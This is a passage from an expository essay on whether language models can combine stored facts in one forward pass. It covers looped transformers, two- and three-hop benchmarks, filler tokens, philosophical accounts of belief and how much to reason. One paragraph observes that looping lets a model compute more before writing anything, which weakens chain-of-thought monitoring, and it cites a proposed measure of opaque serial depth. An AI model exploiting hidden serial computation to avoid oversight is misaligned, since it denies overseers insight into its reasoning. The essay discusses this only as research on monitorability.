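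With the best mixture of texts, the models correctly answered 76 per cent of new questions about people in this group. For people described only in biographies, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 per cent in every version of the experiment. Some mixtures made the models forget single facts about these people, but accuracy was just as low when the models still recalled 97 per cent of those facts.

The wording of the combined statements also mattered. Statements that named the friend gave an accuracy of only 2 per cent by themselves, while statements that left the name out raised it to between 54 and 71 per cent. A model that is always given the name gets no practice at supplying it, although a person would probably find that version more helpful because it spells out the inference.

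Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a likely cause inside a small transformer with eight layers. When the model recalls a single fact, it finds the answer by about layer 5, and the upper layers only have to output it. In a two-hop question, the model has found only the intermediate name by layer 5, so the upper layers must look up the second fact. They could do this only for facts that had served as the second half of some question in training. For all other facts, they had learned to output a result but not to use it to look up another fact. Accuracy improved substantially when the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on single facts, presented in the internal form that a two-hop question produces.

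### Running the same layers twice

If the lower layers can look up any fact and the upper layers can't, an engineer could run the same layers twice, so that the model finds Hay on the first run and Hay's birthplace on the second. Researchers call such a model a *looped transformer*.

In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on single facts from two separate worlds of 500 invented entities each, but on two-hop questions from only one of them. An ordinary transformer answered almost none of the questions about the other world correctly. A looped transformer correctly answered 71.1 per cent of new questions about the world whose two-hop questions it had been trained on, but only 8.3 per cent about the other.

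In this second failure, the model found the right middle item but represented it in a form that its own lookup couldn't use properly. After the first run, the researchers could read off the correct item with near certainty. The model could also recall any single fact in one run, so it had enough time for the second lookup. But the numbers that represented the item after the first run had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the numbers that represent the same item when it appears in a text. On this scale, 1 means that two lists point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated.

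Fu and colleagues then intervened between the two runs, mixing the model's representation of the item it had found with the usual representation of that item's name, in about equal parts. Accuracy in both worlds rose to nearly 100 per cent without any further training. DiscoLoop, a design that builds this correction into the model, was also nearly perfect in both worlds.

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, November 2026) showed that this success is fragile. Zhang and Chen used the same kind of worlds but wrote the facts as short, fixed-format sentences. DiscoLoop then answered at most 1.2 per cent of the questions about the second world correctly, no better than a plain looped model or an ordinary transformer. Their explanation is that DiscoLoop also feeds back the answer from its first run, so the second run can copy that answer and training no longer forces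 it to look anything up.

They built three new looped designs that prevent this copying while passing the middle item to the second run as if it were a word in the text. Two of the three got nearly everything right when trained only on the answer to each question. The most successful design did less well when trained to predict every word, as real language models are. Over six training runs, its accuracy on the second world peaked at 78 per cent on average, then declined, ending anywhere between 14 and 86 per cent. During the decline, the model could still recall both facts but became worse at combining them.

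These are tiny models, and it's unclear how much of this carries over to large ones. Looping also makes a model harder to monitor by reading its chain of thought, because the model can compute more before it writes anything down. Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a measure of this based on the longest series of computations that doesn't pass through readable text. Running four layers twice gives a series of eight.

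### What newer models can do

Large models have improved a great deal since GPT-4o. In tests from the start of 2026, models had to answer questions without a chain of thought. One example is which chemical element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death. (He was 86, so the answer is radon.) A three-hop question might be what the state flower is of the nth US state to join the union, where n is Pushkin's age at death.

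| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. Users can't switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so the tester counted an answer as wrong if any reasoning came with it. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected. But newer models have come out since, so the table probably understates what models can do at the end of 2026.

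In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that models would still struggle with such questions three years later. One of his examples was the sum of the atomic number of uranium and Euler's age at death. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 both answered it correctly in all 128 attempts.

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts that include irrelevant filler after the question, in the form of the numbers from 1 to 300. Without the filler, Gemini 3 Pro's score falls from 60 to 46 per cent on two-hop questions and from 34 to 18 per cent on three-hop questions. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports a smaller effect in mathematics, where filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 per cent on fairly easy competition problems. The filler goes through the layers at the same time as the question, so it doesn't make the computation deeper, but it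 may help by letting the model do more computation in parallel. This is compatible with He and colleagues' result, which allows filler to help only with computations that a fixed number of layers can do.

Recall seems to be a large part of the remaining difficulty. When the prompt contained tables with all the facts for each hop, and repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 answered all two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 per cent of those with four hops. Smaller models may be unable to combine facts even when the prompt supplies them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave models with up to 8 billion parameters the birth years of three people, Ann among them, and three further statements that each matched somebody else to one of these years, for instance by saying that Bob's birth year was the same as Ann's. The models then had to complete a sentence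 about Bob's birth year. The best models were right about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of other text. These models had not been further trained to act as assistants.

### What the models believe

Under Bjerring and Skipper's dynamic model, Balesni and colleagues' four language models were one easy step away from knowing where Russ's spouse was born, but they couldn't take that step at all in a single forward pass. The dynamic model can't easily explain this by saying that the language models can't apply the rule for combining two facts in one pass. GPT-4o would then need one rule that works well for countries and another that hardly works for years, and Karmim and colleagues' models would need one that covers only certain people, so the set of rules would be little more than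 a record of the questions each model gets right.

Soysal's time threshold describes the effect of a chain of thought much better. GPT-4o had very few beliefs about who won a prize in the year some person was born if the threshold is one forward pass, but a great many if it leaves time for a sentence or two of reasoning. The stored facts are the same in both cases, but the longer limit changes what the model can act on. An access table in Elga and Rayo's style would have one row for each condition.

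A language model can also miss a consequence when it has enough time to derive it. Fu and colleagues' looped model had time for both lookups and had already found the middle item, but it failed until the researchers changed the form of that item. This is close to Kirsh's point that information is explicit only for a system that can read it quickly. To predict which consequences a language model will miss, one would need to know how it learned each fact, in what form it passes on its intermediate results, and how much time it has.

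All this assumes that the models believed the two facts, which is open to dispute. Language models trained on sentences like "A is B" often can't infer that B is A. Someone who believed that Russ is married to Hay could surely say who is married to Hay. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the combined statements in their experiment taught "entity-specific associations rather than a reusable composition logic", and a sceptic could say that the models learned the single facts as mere associations too. On an account like Stalnaker's, whether a model believes a fact is partly a matter of degree. A model that can use a fact to answer 30 wordings of a question and to write a correct chain of thought has learned more than a stock phrase, but it can use the fact for fewer purposes than a person could.

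Correct answers are also hard to interpret. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether models break a question into single hops or store the combined relation as a unit. A model that had stored "Russ's spouse was born in Showing" would have a third belief and would not need to infer anything. Testing models on invented facts rules out most such cases, but Balesni and colleagues warn that it may also cause failures, because fine-tuning on artificial facts is very different from how models normally learn.

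It's also debatable whether a single forward pass is the right condition to test. If a woman needs a moment to remember where her husband's mother was born, we would still say she knows it. For a model that normally reasons before it answers, what it can do with a short chain of thought is probably closer to what we ordinarily mean by belief. A single pass is better evidence of what the model can use while choosing the next word.

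### When more reasoning pays

A model that can write out its reasoning should write little for easy questions and more for hard ones where reasoning helps, because each written step takes computation.

*TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on 125 interactive puzzles of the kind that websites use to keep out automated programs. Setting the models to think harder helped only some of them. Strong and weak models differed in how they distributed their thinking across tasks, not in how much they did in total. The paper ranked the tasks by how often ten models failed at them, then compared each model's thinking on the hardest and easiest quarters. Stronger models put more of their effort into the hard tasks, while weaker ones thought for almost as long about the easy tasks as the hard ones. This doesn't prove that the strong models succeeded because they distributed their effort well, since a model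 that understands a puzzle better may also be better at noticing that it's easy.

Longer reasoning can also accompany worse results. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), models answered questions about what characters in a story believe, including what they believe about one another's beliefs. Wrong answers were concentrated in the longest responses, most clearly on the most complex of the three tests, so a very long response is a reason to doubt the answer. The paper interprets this pattern as harm from slow thinking, but the lengths alone don't show that the extra thinking caused the errors. A model may also write more when it is stuck on a question it would have got wrong anyway.

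A deadline makes it harder to choose how much reasoning to write out. In experiments with models whose reasoning effort users can adjust, low effort sometimes gave better results when time was short, although high effort could produce more correct answers if the model had time to finish. Similarly, when He and colleagues kept only the first part of a chain of thought, the models' performance depended on how often that part already stated the answer. The agent in the school with 6,299 pupils can stop at any point and still have a useful estimate, because each division that leaves a remainder improves it. A language model that may have to stop early should either plan a short chain from the start or write down its current best answer as it reasons.
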